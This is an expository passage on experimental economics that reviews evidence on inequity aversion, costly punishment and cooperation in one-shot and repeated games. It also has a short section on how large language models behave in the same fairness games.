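People also differ in why they punish. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, had 2,010 people in Britain and the United States play six similar games, including one in which a computer decided whether to steal and one in which punishment couldn't narrow the gap in payoffs. About 43% never punished anyone. Another 13% exactly matched a pattern of punishing only to avoid being behind or to make everyone's payoffs more equal. Only 2.5% matched the patterns for revenge, deterrence or enforcing a norm against theft, and about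 41% fitted none of these.

This probably makes revenge look rarer than it is. To match the revenge pattern, a person had to punish theft in five games, including the one where the computer had decided, while matching the pattern for avoiding being behind required punishing in only one. Nobody in these games was behind unless someone had stolen from them, so a person who punished only thieves who ended up richer might have disliked the inequality, or might have resented the theft but thought it worth punishing only when the thief came out ahead.

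Telling these two motives apart requires cases where payoffs are unequal but no one has done anything wrong, and the evidence from such cases is mixed. Christopher Dawes and colleagues assigned people unequal incomes at random and found that people paid to reduce the highest incomes. But *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality* (Marczyk, 2017) found that people did not reliably punish a player who had created inequality without imposing a cost on anyone.

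Researchers can also reduce the inequality and see whether people still punish. Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono (2026), in *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment*, had 320 people in France play a single public goods game in groups of four. In half the groups, a tax redistributed the earnings before anyone could punish. The tax did not significantly reduce the punishment of low contributors. In groups that started with very unequal endowments, richer players received more punishment, but only when there was no tax. That analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

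Punishers need not be trying to teach anyone a lesson. In an experiment reported in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* by Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), victims and observers often paid for punishment that the target would never learn about, which supports Fudenberg and Pathak's similar finding.

### Rewarding kindness

Good intentions seem to matter less than bad ones. In an experiment by Charness, either an employer or a random device set workers' wages, and the workers then chose how much effort to make. High wages led to equally high effort in both cases, and low wages led to only slightly less effort when an employer had chosen them than when the device had. Fehr and Schmidt also describe an experiment by Gary Bolton, Jordi Brandts and Axel Ockenfels in which second movers rewarded a deliberate kindness no more than the same action when the first mover had no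 choice.

Other studies found that intentions do affect kind behavior. James Cox found that people gave about a third more to someone who had trusted them with money than they did when the experimenter had set the same starting amounts. In the game with giving and taking, B also rewarded deliberate gifts more than random ones. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that inequity aversion and a concern for the total payoff explain most kind behavior, and that intentions matter more for punishment. This suggests that people may match others' contributions largely because of the payoffs, but punish free riders partly for choosing to free ride.

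### Equality against efficiency

People may also want the group to earn as much as possible, even if the result is less equal. Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel (2004) tested this with games in which player B chose how to divide money among three people and got the same amount whatever she chose. The table shows two of these games. The gap column adds up the differences between B's payoff and each of the others'.

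| Payoffs of A, B and C | Total | Sum of B's gaps | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 4, 5 | 23 | 11 | 60% |
| 11, 4, 6 | 21 | 9 | 7% |
| 8, 4, 7 | 19 | 7 | 33% |
| | | | |
| 11, 12, 2 | 25 | 11 | 27% |
| 8, 12, 3 | 23 | 13 | 20% |
| 5, 12, 4 | 21 | 15 | 53% |

In the first game, B is always the poorest, so an inequity-averse B should choose 8, 4, 7. Most people instead chose the option with the largest total. In the second game, Fehr and Schmidt's linear model predicts 11, 12, 2, which has the smallest gaps and the largest total, but most people chose the option best for the poorest player. Squaring the gaps, as in the repair for the dictator game, would favor the middle option. Charness and Rabin's basic model can account for the most popular choice in both games.

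All 30 people in the first game were economics or business students, who learn early to value a larger total. Fehr, Michael Naef and Klaus Schmidt repeated the game with 458 people. Among those from other backgrounds, 51% chose the most equal division and 28% chose the largest total, compared with 26% and 56% of economists.

Charness and Rabin found that some people will give up money to help someone else, even when it leaves them behind. Given a choice between 400 each and a split of 375 for themselves and 750 for the other person, 49% chose the unequal split. Neither a selfish nor an inequity-averse person would do that. But helping was very cheap, since each unit the chooser gave up brought the other person 14.

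In 480 effort decisions from experiments with employers and workers, each unit a worker gave up raised the pair's combined payoff by about five units on average. Workers let the employer end up ahead less than 2% of the time. Fehr and Schmidt suggest that people care less about the combined payoff when raising it requires a larger sacrifice or when both people can affect the outcome.

Concern for the group's total payoff also fails to explain why cooperation declines. James Andreoni and John Miller estimated people's concern for others from dictator games and used it to predict contributions to a public good. The predictions were fairly accurate for the first round but far off for the last, when contributions are usually very low. Someone who values the group's total has as much reason to contribute in the last round as in the first, whereas an inequity-averse or reciprocal person has less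 reason once enough others have stopped.

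## Measured parameters and whether they predict what a person does

Andreoni and Miller predicted contributions from measured preferences. To do the same with Fehr and Schmidt's model, a researcher needs an α and a β for each person. The 1999 distribution describes a whole population, so it doesn't give each person's values.

### From choices to numbers

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, measured both parameters for the same people, and others have since copied their method.

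They estimated α with the ultimatum game. Each person said which of 21 possible offers out of £20 they would accept. Someone who refuses £5 but accepts £6 is probably indifferent at about £5.50. Accepting that amount would leave them £9 behind the proposer, while refusing would leave both with nothing, so 5.5 − 9α = 0 and α is about 0.61.

In the linear model, an ordinary dictator game shows only whether β is above or below 0.5. Blanco and colleagues instead gave each dictator 21 choices between keeping £20, with nothing for the other person, and an equal outcome that ranged from £0 each to £20 each. Someone who first prefers the equal outcome at £11 each is indifferent at about £10.50. Keeping everything has a utility of 20 − 20β, and setting this equal to 10.5 gives a β of 0.475.

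Fehr and Schmidt had inferred β from ultimatum offers, but an offer reflects fear of refusal as well as guilt. In Blanco and colleagues' sample, so many responders insisted on a large share that even a selfish proposer would have earned most, on average, by offering half. If proposers had known this, selfish and guilt-averse ones alike would have offered half, and β could not have been inferred from their offers.

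The method is less precise at the extremes. A responder who accepts every offer gets an α of 0, although they might like a richer person to have more. One who refuses any offer below half gets 4.5, although the true value could be higher. Blanco and colleagues left out the 11 of 72 participants who switched back and forth between options.

Structural estimation infers α and β from many choices at once. The researcher calculates the utility of every option for a given α and β, and assumes that people usually choose the option with the highest utility but sometimes make mistakes. In a common version, the probability of choosing option k is proportional to exp(Uₖ/μ), where μ measures how random people's choices are. A computer searches for the values of α, β and μ that make the actual choices most likely. For all participants in Blanco and colleagues' experiment combined, the best-fitting values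 were α = 0.91 and β = 0.38.

This approach can also include what people expect others to do. In *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) applied it to a large representative sample of the Dutch population. Their model predicted choices much better when it used people's stated expectations than when it assumed those expectations were correct. They also found that the dislike of being behind grows more slowly as the gap widens, and that young and highly educated people were less averse to inequity.

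### What 289 estimates add up to

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, collected 145 estimates of α and 144 of β from 40 articles. They gave more weight to precise estimates and adjusted for some studies supplying many estimates. The table compares their averages with those implied by the 1999 distribution, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Mean α | Mean β |
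|---|---|---|
| 1999 distribution | 0.85 | 0.315 |
| All estimates | 0.467 (0.302 to 0.642) | 0.331 (0.266 to 0.396) |
| Estimates from games | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Estimates from individual choices | 0.24 | 0.37 |

An earlier version, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (2022), used 85 estimates and found averages of 0.426 for α and 0.290 for β, so more than tripling the data changed the averages little. Fehr and Schmidt's average for β is close to the later version's, but their average for α is almost twice as high. A responder with α = 0.85 refuses offers below 31% of the sum, and one with α = 0.467 refuses offers below 24%.

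The overall averages combine very different results. Of the variation in α, 42% is between estimates within the same study and 58% is between studies, with almost none due to sampling error. The type of task explains part of this variation. In a game such as the ultimatum game, both people's actions affect the payoffs, whereas in an individual choice one person divides money with a passive recipient. Estimates of α are more than three times as high in games as in individual choices, and the estimates from games nearly match the 1999 figure.

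Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that α measured in games also captures reciprocity, which fits the evidence that responders react to a proposer's intentions. People seem much less envious in individual choices, where nobody has done anything to resent. The unweighted median α from those choices is −0.07. A negative α means that people would give up a little money to help someone who is already richer.

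The estimates give little support to the restriction β ≤ α. In 83 of the 140 cases with estimates of both parameters, β was at least as large as α. Correcting for possible publication bias lowers the average α to 0.34 and raises the average β to about 0.40, which reverses their order. Nunnari and Pozzi don't find compelling evidence of this bias, and the correction may be misleading because the "missing" estimates include values so extreme that few people would plausibly have them. Even without the correction, the two averages are too close to show that envy is the stronger motive.

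An average may also describe hardly anyone. In one of the studies in the meta-analysis, Adrian Bruhin, Fehr and Daniel Schunk sorted people into three types. About 40% had an α of −0.16, 47% had −0.07 and 12% had 0.44. The average is −0.04, almost the same as a selfish person's, although one person in eight was clearly envious and many others were willing to help someone richer.

Fehr and Charness conclude from studies of how people divide money that a considerable majority of the general population is either averse to inequality or altruistic. This supports the broad idea of social preferences more than it supports Fehr and Schmidt's account of cooperation, because an altruist without envy may contribute to a public good but has no reason in the model to pay to punish a free rider.

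### The same people in four games

Blanco and colleagues tested whether a person's α and β predict their behavior in other games. Students at Royal Holloway in England each played four two-person games: the ultimatum game, the modified dictator game, a public goods game, and a sequential prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, each player had £10, and every £1 contributed returned £0.70 to each player. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got £14 if both cooperated and £10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got £17 and the cooperator got £7.

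In games with two roles, participants made decisions in both. They didn't find out what anyone else had chosen until the end, so they couldn't learn from one game to the next or retaliate. The experimenters then paid them for one randomly chosen game.

The distribution of α in the 61 people analyzed was close to the one Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. β was higher than they had assumed, with 56% of people at 0.5 or above instead of 40%. The two parameters were unrelated (a correlation of −0.03), and 23 people had a β greater than their α.

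Blanco and colleagues then used the model to predict what each person would do. Someone with β above 0.5 should offer half in the ultimatum game. Someone with β below 0.3 should contribute nothing to the public good and should defect even after a first mover cooperates, while someone with a higher β should return the cooperation. A first mover who knows how common each β is should cooperate if their α is below 0.52.

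| Choice | People predicted to make it | People who made it | Share of those predicted to | Share of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half | 33 | 29 | 55% | 42% |
| Contribute nothing | 20 | 17 | 35% | 24% |
| Return cooperation | 41 | 23 | 46% | 20% |
| Cooperate first | 30 | 21 | 33% | 35% |

The totals in the first two columns are fairly close for offers, contributions and first moves, and chance could explain the differences. If the experimenters had recruited different people for each game, they would have counted these as three successes. But the last two columns show that the people who made each choice were often not the ones the model predicted would make it. Of the 20 people whose β was too low for the model to predict any contribution, 13 contributed.

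The model predicted that people would return cooperation far more often than they did, but people with a high β were still more than twice as likely to return it as people with a low β.

These results don't rule out a modest link between the parameters and the other choices. The groups were small, and three of the four differences were in the predicted direction. Blanco and colleagues also measured each parameter from a single switching point, and any measurement error would weaken its relationship with other behavior. In the model, some of these choices also depend on what people expect others to do. A person with a low β may offer half for fear of refusal, and one with a high β may contribute nothing if they expect others to free-ride. But the model predicts that nobody would have contributed to the public good if they had known the true mix of types, and 44 of the 61 people did contribute.

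People behaved somewhat consistently across the games. Those who returned cooperation also tended to make higher ultimatum offers (a correlation of 0.49), cooperate as first movers (0.43) and contribute more to the public good (0.41). Nine people offered half, cooperated in both roles and contributed at least half their money, while eleven did none of these things. People apparently differ in how cooperative they are, but α and β capture only part of the difference.

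The model finds it particularly hard to explain why people who cooperate when moving first also tend to cooperate when moving second. A person needs a low α to risk cooperating first and a high β to return cooperation, so there is no obvious reason for the same people to do both. Blanco and colleagues suggest that people expect others to act as they would themselves, so someone who would return cooperation is more confident that a partner will too.

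Blanco and colleagues conclude that the formula captures different motives in different games, and that these motives are only weakly related within a person. The formula can therefore describe behaviour in each game well even if it doesn't describe any individual well. They expect parameters measured in one game to predict behaviour reliably only in games where the same motives matter, and those games are hard to identify in advance.

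### Stated and revealed preferences

Beranek, Cubitt and Gächter (2015), in *Stated and Revealed Inequality Aversion in Three Subject Pools*, repeated the two measurements with 717 people: students in Nottingham and Izmir, and American adults recruited through Amazon's online labor market. Between 46% and 59% of each group had an α below 0.4, compared with 31% in Blanco and colleagues' sample. The mean α was higher than the mean β in all three groups, but the median α was lower than the median β, because a minority of very demanding responders pulled the mean α up. In Izmir, for instance, 24% were in the highest category, an α of at least 4.5.

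The same people also rated how satisfied they would be with outcomes of imaginary disputes over land or an invention. These questions updated the 1989 study that Fehr and Schmidt had cited for the restriction β ≤ α. The ratings agreed with the earlier study, with 77% to 87% of people disliking being behind at least as much as being ahead. The choices, which affected what people were paid, often implied that they disliked being ahead more, and the α measured from ratings correlated only weakly with the α measured from choices.

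The restriction therefore fits what people say about inequality better than it fits their choices. But comparing the two parameters from choices isn't quite fair, because this method measures α in a game and β in an individual choice. Nunnari and Pozzi's results suggest that both estimates are higher than they would be if α were measured in an individual choice and β in a game.

Blanco and colleagues found no correlation between α and β. This is a bigger problem for Fehr and Schmidt's punishment result, because the 61% figure in that result depends on the most envious people also being the most guilt-prone.

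### The dispute over the 1999 numbers

The type distribution was also central to an unusually sharp exchange in the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*. In *Experimental economics*, Binmore and Shaked (2010) used research on inequity aversion as a case study to argue that experimental economists should tighten their standards. They objected that the ultimatum data didn't determine the distribution, that Fehr and Schmidt had changed it in later work, and that even the new version didn't fit the later data.

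Fehr and Schmidt replied that they had never claimed to have found the only distribution consistent with ultimatum games. They had many degrees of freedom in choosing one, and had called the test "rather crude" in their 1999 paper. The objection is still correct, because a distribution they could have chosen differently can show that one set of preferences might fit several games, but not that people have those preferences.

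Fehr and Schmidt changed the distribution in three later papers on contracts and property rights, where they assumed that 60% of people are selfish and the other 40% have α = 2 and β = 0.6. They explained that solving the contract games with four types would have been very tedious. They also said that they had used the same two types in all three papers, which answers the charge that they refitted the model to each new data set.

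But the two distributions aren't interchangeable. Under the new one, 60% of responders in an ultimatum game would accept almost nothing, and the rest would insist on 40%. A selfish proposer with $10 would be indifferent between offering almost nothing and offering $4, which everyone would accept, because he would expect to keep about $6 either way. Under the 1999 distribution, he would clearly prefer to offer a third. If even slightly more people were selfish, the simplified model would predict the near-zero offers that proposers rarely make.

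The contract papers also contain Fehr and Schmidt's best defense of their model. In an experiment with Alexander Klein, employers could offer a trust contract, with a generous wage in advance, or a bonus contract, with a voluntary bonus after the work was done. The model predicted the workers' average effort closely (5.4, against an actual 5.2) but badly underestimated the average bonus (6.2, against 10.4). More importantly, it implies that bonus contracts will outperform trust contracts whatever the mix of types, and employers did choose them 88% of the time. The dispute over the distribution of types doesn't affect conclusions that hold for any mix, such as the result that fair-minded people bid like selfish ones in competitive markets. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged, however, that the contract experiments weren't designed to test inequity aversion and that the model predicted individuals'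 behavior less well.

Binmore and Shaked preferred to explain behavior by social norms that people bring into the laboratory. In their view, the way an experimenter presents a game triggers a norm, which people abandon over time if it doesn't lead to an equilibrium. Fehr and Schmidt objected that such an account can explain any result unless it specifies which norm will apply. The criticism is fair, but Fehr and Schmidt's own punishment result is also compatible with almost any level of contribution.

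In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked said that nobody had refuted their factual claims, and that the only real question was whether Fehr and Schmidt had proceeded scientifically. They also pointed out that somewhat fewer than half of inexperienced players defect in prisoner's dilemma experiments, but about 90% do so after roughly ten trials.

### Kindness or confusion

That decline might mean that cooperators give up on partners who don't cooperate. It might also mean that many people cooperate by mistake at first and then learn what pays. A selfish player in a public goods game should contribute nothing, so any mistake they make looks like generosity. James Andreoni raised this possibility in a 1995 paper, where he asked whether cooperation was due to "kindness or confusion".

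The biologists Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West later made a stronger case for confusion. In a 2013 paper, they reported that people contributed similar amounts even when nobody had told them that their contributions benefited others. In a 2016 paper with Claire El Mouden, they had people play with computers, which can't benefit from money. Many players still gave more when the computers gave more, as conditional cooperators do with human partners. If people match a computer's contributions, matching another person's doesn't show that they care about fairness. They may wrongly believe that contributing pays when others contribute.

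A defender of social preferences could argue that people carry habits of fairness over to computers, just as they may carry habits from everyday life into anonymous experiments. If so, contributions are a poor measure of how much someone cares about the other players' payoffs. Blanco and colleagues' results fit the confusion hypothesis in this respect, since most of the people whose other choices showed little guilt contributed anyway.

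Confusion is a much less convincing explanation for simpler decisions. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second mover knows what the first mover did and only has to choose between two outcomes. Cooperating costs her £3 either way, since she gets £14 instead of £17 if the first mover cooperated and £7 instead of £10 if he defected. But 38% of second movers cooperated after cooperation and about 7% after defection. If they had cared only about money and chosen carelessly, the two rates should have been about equal.

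The modified dictator game is even simpler, because only one person makes a decision. More than half of the participants preferred £10 or less each to keeping £20 while the other person got nothing. A misunderstanding about the gains from contributing also can't explain why some players in Zurich paid to punish free riders in the last round. Confusion probably inflates contributions to public goods, especially from beginners, but it doesn't explain all the behavior that led economists to propose social preferences.

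### Language models in the same games

Researchers have recently begun to estimate these parameters for large language models, using one-shot versions of the same games. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) had Google's small Gemma-7B model play the ultimatum game 100 times for each sum from 2 to 10 units. They estimated an α of about 0.45 and a β of about 0.54, and described this as a reversal of the usual human pattern, in which α is larger.

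The comparison is weaker than it seems. Gemma's α is almost the same as Nunnari and Pozzi's human average of 0.467, and β was at least as large as α in most of the human estimates too. Gemma also accepted practically any positive offer. A responder who accepts 1 unit out of 10 can't have an α above 0.125, but accepting 1 unit out of 4 is compatible with an α as high as 0.5. The estimate may therefore depend heavily on the small sums, where even the lowest positive offer was fairly generous. Corazzini and colleagues also inferred β from average offers, which has the same drawback as in human experiments.

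Models and people differ more clearly in how they punish as uninvolved observers. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 people with four language models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1). One player divided 30 points with another, and an observer with 10 points could give up between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the divider's earnings.

All four models punished more often than people and were generally less sensitive to cost. GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more. The two models trained to reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to cost and closer to people. People punished more as the division became more unequal, whereas the models' punishment jumped as soon as the division changed from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high.

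Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't produce such a jump. The observer has fewer points than both players even when they divide the 30 points equally. If punishment is free, she prefers to punish a 15–15 split when her α is more than twice her β, and a 16–14 split when it is more than 1.67 times her β. Because these thresholds are so close, the formula predicts nearly as much punishment for the equal split as for the unequal one. The models seem to apply a rule that shares should be equal, rather than reduce the gap between their own payoff and other people's.

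Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied the internal workings of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In the dictator game, the model gave away 46.4% of the money on average, compared with about 28% for people. Its average was 49.1% when the instructions described the decision-maker as generous and 22.1% when that one word was changed to make the decision-maker selfish. An α or β measured for such a model may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

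Zhang and colleagues then found a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguished its generous answers from its selfish ones. Strengthening this pattern made the model more generous in the dictator game, and also in public goods, ultimatum and trust games, while weakening it made the model less generous. In the trust game, where the model could send money to a partner who might return some of it, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money. It sent 43.2% when the researchers strengthened the pattern and 2.8% when they weakened it.

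A single internal pattern can thus shift the model's choices in several games. But without any intervention, it gave away almost half its money in the dictator game and sent only a sixth in the trust game. The amount sent in the trust game also depends on the expected return, so a measure of the model's generosity alone would have predicted its cooperation poorly.

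## What repetition adds, and what one-shot fairness models miss

Fehr and Schmidt's model can't explain how play changes over the rounds of an experiment, which they call an "obvious limitation." They wanted to explain the stable behavior that emerges after several rounds, so they used only last-round data where they could. By then people have had practice, and nobody can hope to be rewarded later for cooperating.

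Using the last round is a sensible way to isolate preferences, but it leaves out any effect of expecting to meet again. A farmer on a Valencian canal had no last round, because he expected to meet the same neighbors in the next dry season. Before crediting fairness with lasting cooperation, it is worth working out how much cooperation the prospect of future rounds could produce among people who care only about themselves.

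### Patience as a substitute for fairness

Suppose two selfish players repeat the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, and after each round there is a chance δ of another. Both play grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting forever. The payoffs are T = 1.75 for defecting on a cooperator, R = 1.5 for mutual cooperation and P = 1 for mutual defection.

A player who keeps cooperating can expect R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

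δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.25/0.75 = 1/3.

Two selfish players can therefore sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least one in three. The threat is credible because once each expects the other to defect, neither gains by cooperating.

Now suppose both players have a β of 0.1. This is too low to sustain cooperation in a single play, which requires a β of at least 0.25. But a player who defects on a cooperator finishes that round 1 ahead, so his utility from defecting falls from 1.75 to 1.65, and the critical δ falls to 0.15/0.65, or about 0.23. In general, the critical δ is (0.25 − β)/(0.75 − β), which reaches zero when β is 0.25. α doesn't affect it, because both players earn the same after the first defection.

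In *Patience or Fairness?*, Duffy and Muñoz-García (2012) describe fairness as a "substitute" for time discounting because players who care about fairness can sustain cooperation at discount factors too low for selfish players. They can do so under a wider range of conditions if they know each other's preferences.

The substitution works only if both players have some guilt, because each must be willing to cooperate. In the population that Fehr and Schmidt assume, 30% of people have a β of zero, so 51% of random pairs include at least one such person. Those pairs need a δ of 1/3, just as two selfish players would. The other 49% could cooperate even in a single play if they trusted each other.

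Envy starts to matter when players are unsure of each other. Game theorists often ask whether cooperation is "risk dominant", which here means that grim trigger does at least as well as always defecting against a partner who is equally likely to do either. For selfish players in this game, that requires a δ of at least 0.5. For inequity-averse players it requires

δ ≥ (0.5 + α − β)/(1 + α − β),

which is above 0.5 whenever α is greater than β. With α = 1 and β = 0.6 it is 0.64. If the chance of another round is 0.6, a selfish player would take the gamble and this fair-minded one wouldn't, although she would be perfectly happy to cooperate with someone she trusted.

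### Too many equilibria

Mutual cooperation is only one of many outcomes that patient players can sustain. By the folk theorem, players who are patient enough can sustain any feasible average payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than they could guarantee themselves.

In this game a player can guarantee 1 per round by always defecting. Two players could cooperate in every round and average 1.5 each, or take turns defecting and average 1.25. Player 2 could also cooperate in every round while player 1 defects every other round, in which case player 1 averages 1.625 and player 2 averages 1.125. Player 2 accepts this because she would get only 1 if cooperation broke down. Both players defecting in every round is also an equilibrium.

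Inequity aversion rules out some of these outcomes. In the lopsided arrangement, player 2 is behind by 0.5 on average, so her utility is 1.125 − 0.5α. If her α is above 0.25, she prefers mutual defection. But mutual defection and mutual cooperation both give the players equal payoffs, so a dislike of inequality gives them no reason to expect one over the other.

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin complained in 1993 that "the theory does not make sharp predictions". Dal Bó and Fréchette quote this remark in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016) and use experiments to find out which equilibria people reach.

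### What people do when a game might always continue

Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data from 15 papers, with 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. After each round of a repeated game, a random draw decided whether the pair would play another, so the experimenters controlled δ. When a game ended, players started a new one, usually with a different partner.

Dal Bó and Fréchette used these data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game with the same relative payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma above.

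| Chance of another round | 0.105 | 0.5 | 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to the probability of another round. With practice, they cooperate much less when that probability is below the critical value of 1/3 and much more when it is far above it, as we would expect if people gradually learn which choices earn more. The need for practice also explains why the earliest experiments, in which people played only one such game in each condition, found a small effect of repetition.

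The critical δ alone is a poor guide to cooperation, though. In the first round of the seventh game, 14% of people cooperated when mutual cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and 49% did when it could. The 49% is an average of widely different rates. In three sets of payoffs with the same 0.875 chance of continuing, the cooperation rates were 86%, 35% and 30%, although cooperation was an equilibrium and risk dominant in all three. The 86% came from the payoffs under which a cooperator lost least if the partner defected.

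Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only when it is worth trying even for a player who doubts that the partner will cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma above, with δ at 0.9, a selfish player should try grim trigger if there is at least a 6% chance that the partner will do the same. A player with α = 1 and β = 0.6 needs a 20% chance, because being exploited hurts her more. In a single play she needs 78%, and the selfish player never cooperates. Repetition makes both players more willing to cooperate, but it affects the selfish player so much more that he becomes the more willing of the two.

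People also seem to use the kind of threats the theory relies on. Always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together accounted for most behavior in 15 of the 17 sets of conditions where researchers had estimated people's strategies or asked for them directly. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. This strategy doesn't fit the theory perfectly, since carrying out its punishment isn't always in the player's interest.

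### Do generous people cooperate more?

If cooperation in repeated games is mostly self-interested, people who are generous elsewhere shouldn't be especially cooperative in them. *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) tested this prediction with 278 people, mostly students in the Boston area.

Each person played about 11 repeated prisoner's dilemmas with different partners. After every round there was a 7/8 chance of another, so a game lasted eight rounds on average. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, for benefit-to-cost ratios of 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. Each player faced only one ratio. The computer reversed one choice in eight at random. Players learned when it had reversed their own choice, but they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

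These errors change what selfish players can achieve. Without errors, the critical δ in this game is the cost divided by the benefit. That is 0.67 at the lowest ratio, 1.5, so a continuation chance of 0.875 would be enough for cooperation at all four ratios. With errors, at least one of the two choices goes wrong in almost a quarter of rounds, and a player who never forgives will soon be defecting. Both players always defecting is then the only equilibrium at the ratio of 1.5. The three higher ratios still have equilibria in which players start by cooperating.

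After the repeated games, participants played a dictator game in which they could give part of $6 to a stranger who would take part later. Forty-five percent gave something, and the average gift was $1.07. Dreber and colleagues compared each person's gift with their behavior in their last four repeated games.

At the lowest ratio, people who had given something cooperated about 16 percentage points more often than people who had given nothing. At the higher ratios the difference was about 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. People who had given nothing were more likely to always defect at the lowest ratio but, if anything, less likely at the higher ratios, perhaps because they had worked out that cooperating earned more.

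Generosity thus predicted cooperation only where self-interest couldn't support it. This contrast is somewhat uncertain because only 72 people with dictator game results played at the lowest ratio. The difference between the 16 points and the 4 points was statistically significant only after Dreber and colleagues controlled for characteristics such as age and gender.

They also asked whether Fehr and Schmidt's preferences could explain the strategies people used. They estimated how common each of 11 strategies was, then calculated what a player would earn on average by using each one against that mix. They repeated the calculation for a player with α = 2 and β = 0.6, the values Fehr and Schmidt used in their later papers for the fair-minded part of the population. The table shows four of the strategies at the lowest and highest ratios, with the best result among all 11 in bold.

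| Strategy | Ratio | Share of players | Average earnings | Average utility if α = 2, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1.5 | 29% | **3.7** | **1.0** |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.5 | 19% | 2.4 | −3.7 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.5 | 5% | 1.5 | −11.3 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 1.5 | 15% | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| | | | | |
| Always defect | 4 | 23% | 21.0 | 9.8 |
| Tit-for-tat | 4 | 7% | 29.0 | 19.9 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 4 | 20% | **29.7** | 15.0 |
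| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 4 | 0% | 28.8 | **20.9** |

Tit-for-two-tats defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row. Suspicious tit-for-tat begins by defecting and then copies the partner.

At the ratio of 1.5, selfish and inequity-averse players should both always defect, so inequity aversion doesn't help explain why most people didn't. At the ratio of 4, lenient strategies such as tit-for-two-tats were popular and earned the most money. An inequity-averse player with an α of 2 would strongly dislike these strategies, because a lenient player sometimes falls far behind a defector. Such a player would do best with suspicious tit-for-tat, which nobody seems to have used.

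Suspicious tit-for-tat's lead over ordinary tit-for-tat is small compared with the uncertainty in these estimates, so its absence isn't strong evidence by itself. The popularity of leniency is a bigger problem for the model. Dreber and colleagues reached the same conclusion whether they compared total earnings over each game or earnings round by round.

Simple altruism did a little better. A player who values each unit the partner earns at 0.22 of their own would find cooperative and uncooperative strategies about equally attractive at the lowest ratio, roughly as people did. But at the ratio of 4, the same player should forgive almost anything, and few people did.

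Self-interest doesn't fully explain people's choices either. At the three higher ratios, 14% to 23% of people always defected, although most cooperative strategies would have earned them more. Dreber and colleagues suspect that these people never discovered that cooperating would earn more. Someone who believes that partners ignore the past has no reason to cooperate, and frequent random errors make that belief hard to correct.

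When asked why they had cooperated, most participants rated earning the most points in the long run above helping the partner, doing the right thing or not upsetting the partner. But people who put more weight on not upsetting the partner cooperated more, at both low and high ratios.

### When cooperation pays one player more

Dreber and colleagues assigned everyone the same α and β instead of measuring them. In *Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality* (2023), Bland, Bochet and colleagues used Blanco and colleagues' method to measure both parameters for 770 students in Indiana and Valencia, who then played repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

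In every version, mutual defection gave each player 3, and a player who defected on a cooperator got 10 while the cooperator got 0. Mutual cooperation gave each player 9 in one version and 6 in another. In a third, it gave one player 9 and the other 6. The chance of another round was either 0.1 or 0.8.

The unequal version tests envy directly. The disadvantaged player has the same monetary incentives as a player in the version that pays 6 each, but in Fehr and Schmidt's model mutual cooperation gives her a utility of 6 − 3α. If her α is above 1, she prefers mutual defection, no matter how likely another round is. The median α in this sample was 1.5, so the model predicts much less cooperation when the rewards are unequal.

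| Payoffs from mutual cooperation | Cooperation when δ = 0.1 | Cooperation when δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 40% | 70% |
| 6 and 6 | 11% | 34% |
| 9 and 6 | 12% | 32% |

Inequality made no visible difference to cooperation. Bland and colleagues ran a version in which the players swapped the rewards of 9 and 6 every round. Cooperation rose to 50%, which fits the higher average reward of 7.5 for the player who would otherwise always get 6.

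Players' α didn't predict whether they cooperated, even among the disadvantaged players, but people with a higher β cooperated somewhat more. The link with β was clear when δ was 0.1 and weaker when it was 0.8. This partly agrees with Dreber and colleagues, who also found that concern for others mattered most when people had little reason to cooperate for the sake of future rounds.

Bland and colleagues suggest that an α measured in the ultimatum game reflects resentment of unfair treatment. In their own experiment, the experimenter set the unequal payoffs, so a disadvantaged player had nobody in the game to resent. If they are right, people may still refuse to cooperate on unequal terms set by the other player.

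### Why contributions decline

When everyone knows which round will be the last, selfish players should defect from the beginning. In practice, people often cooperate at first and then less and less, as they did in Zurich without punishment.

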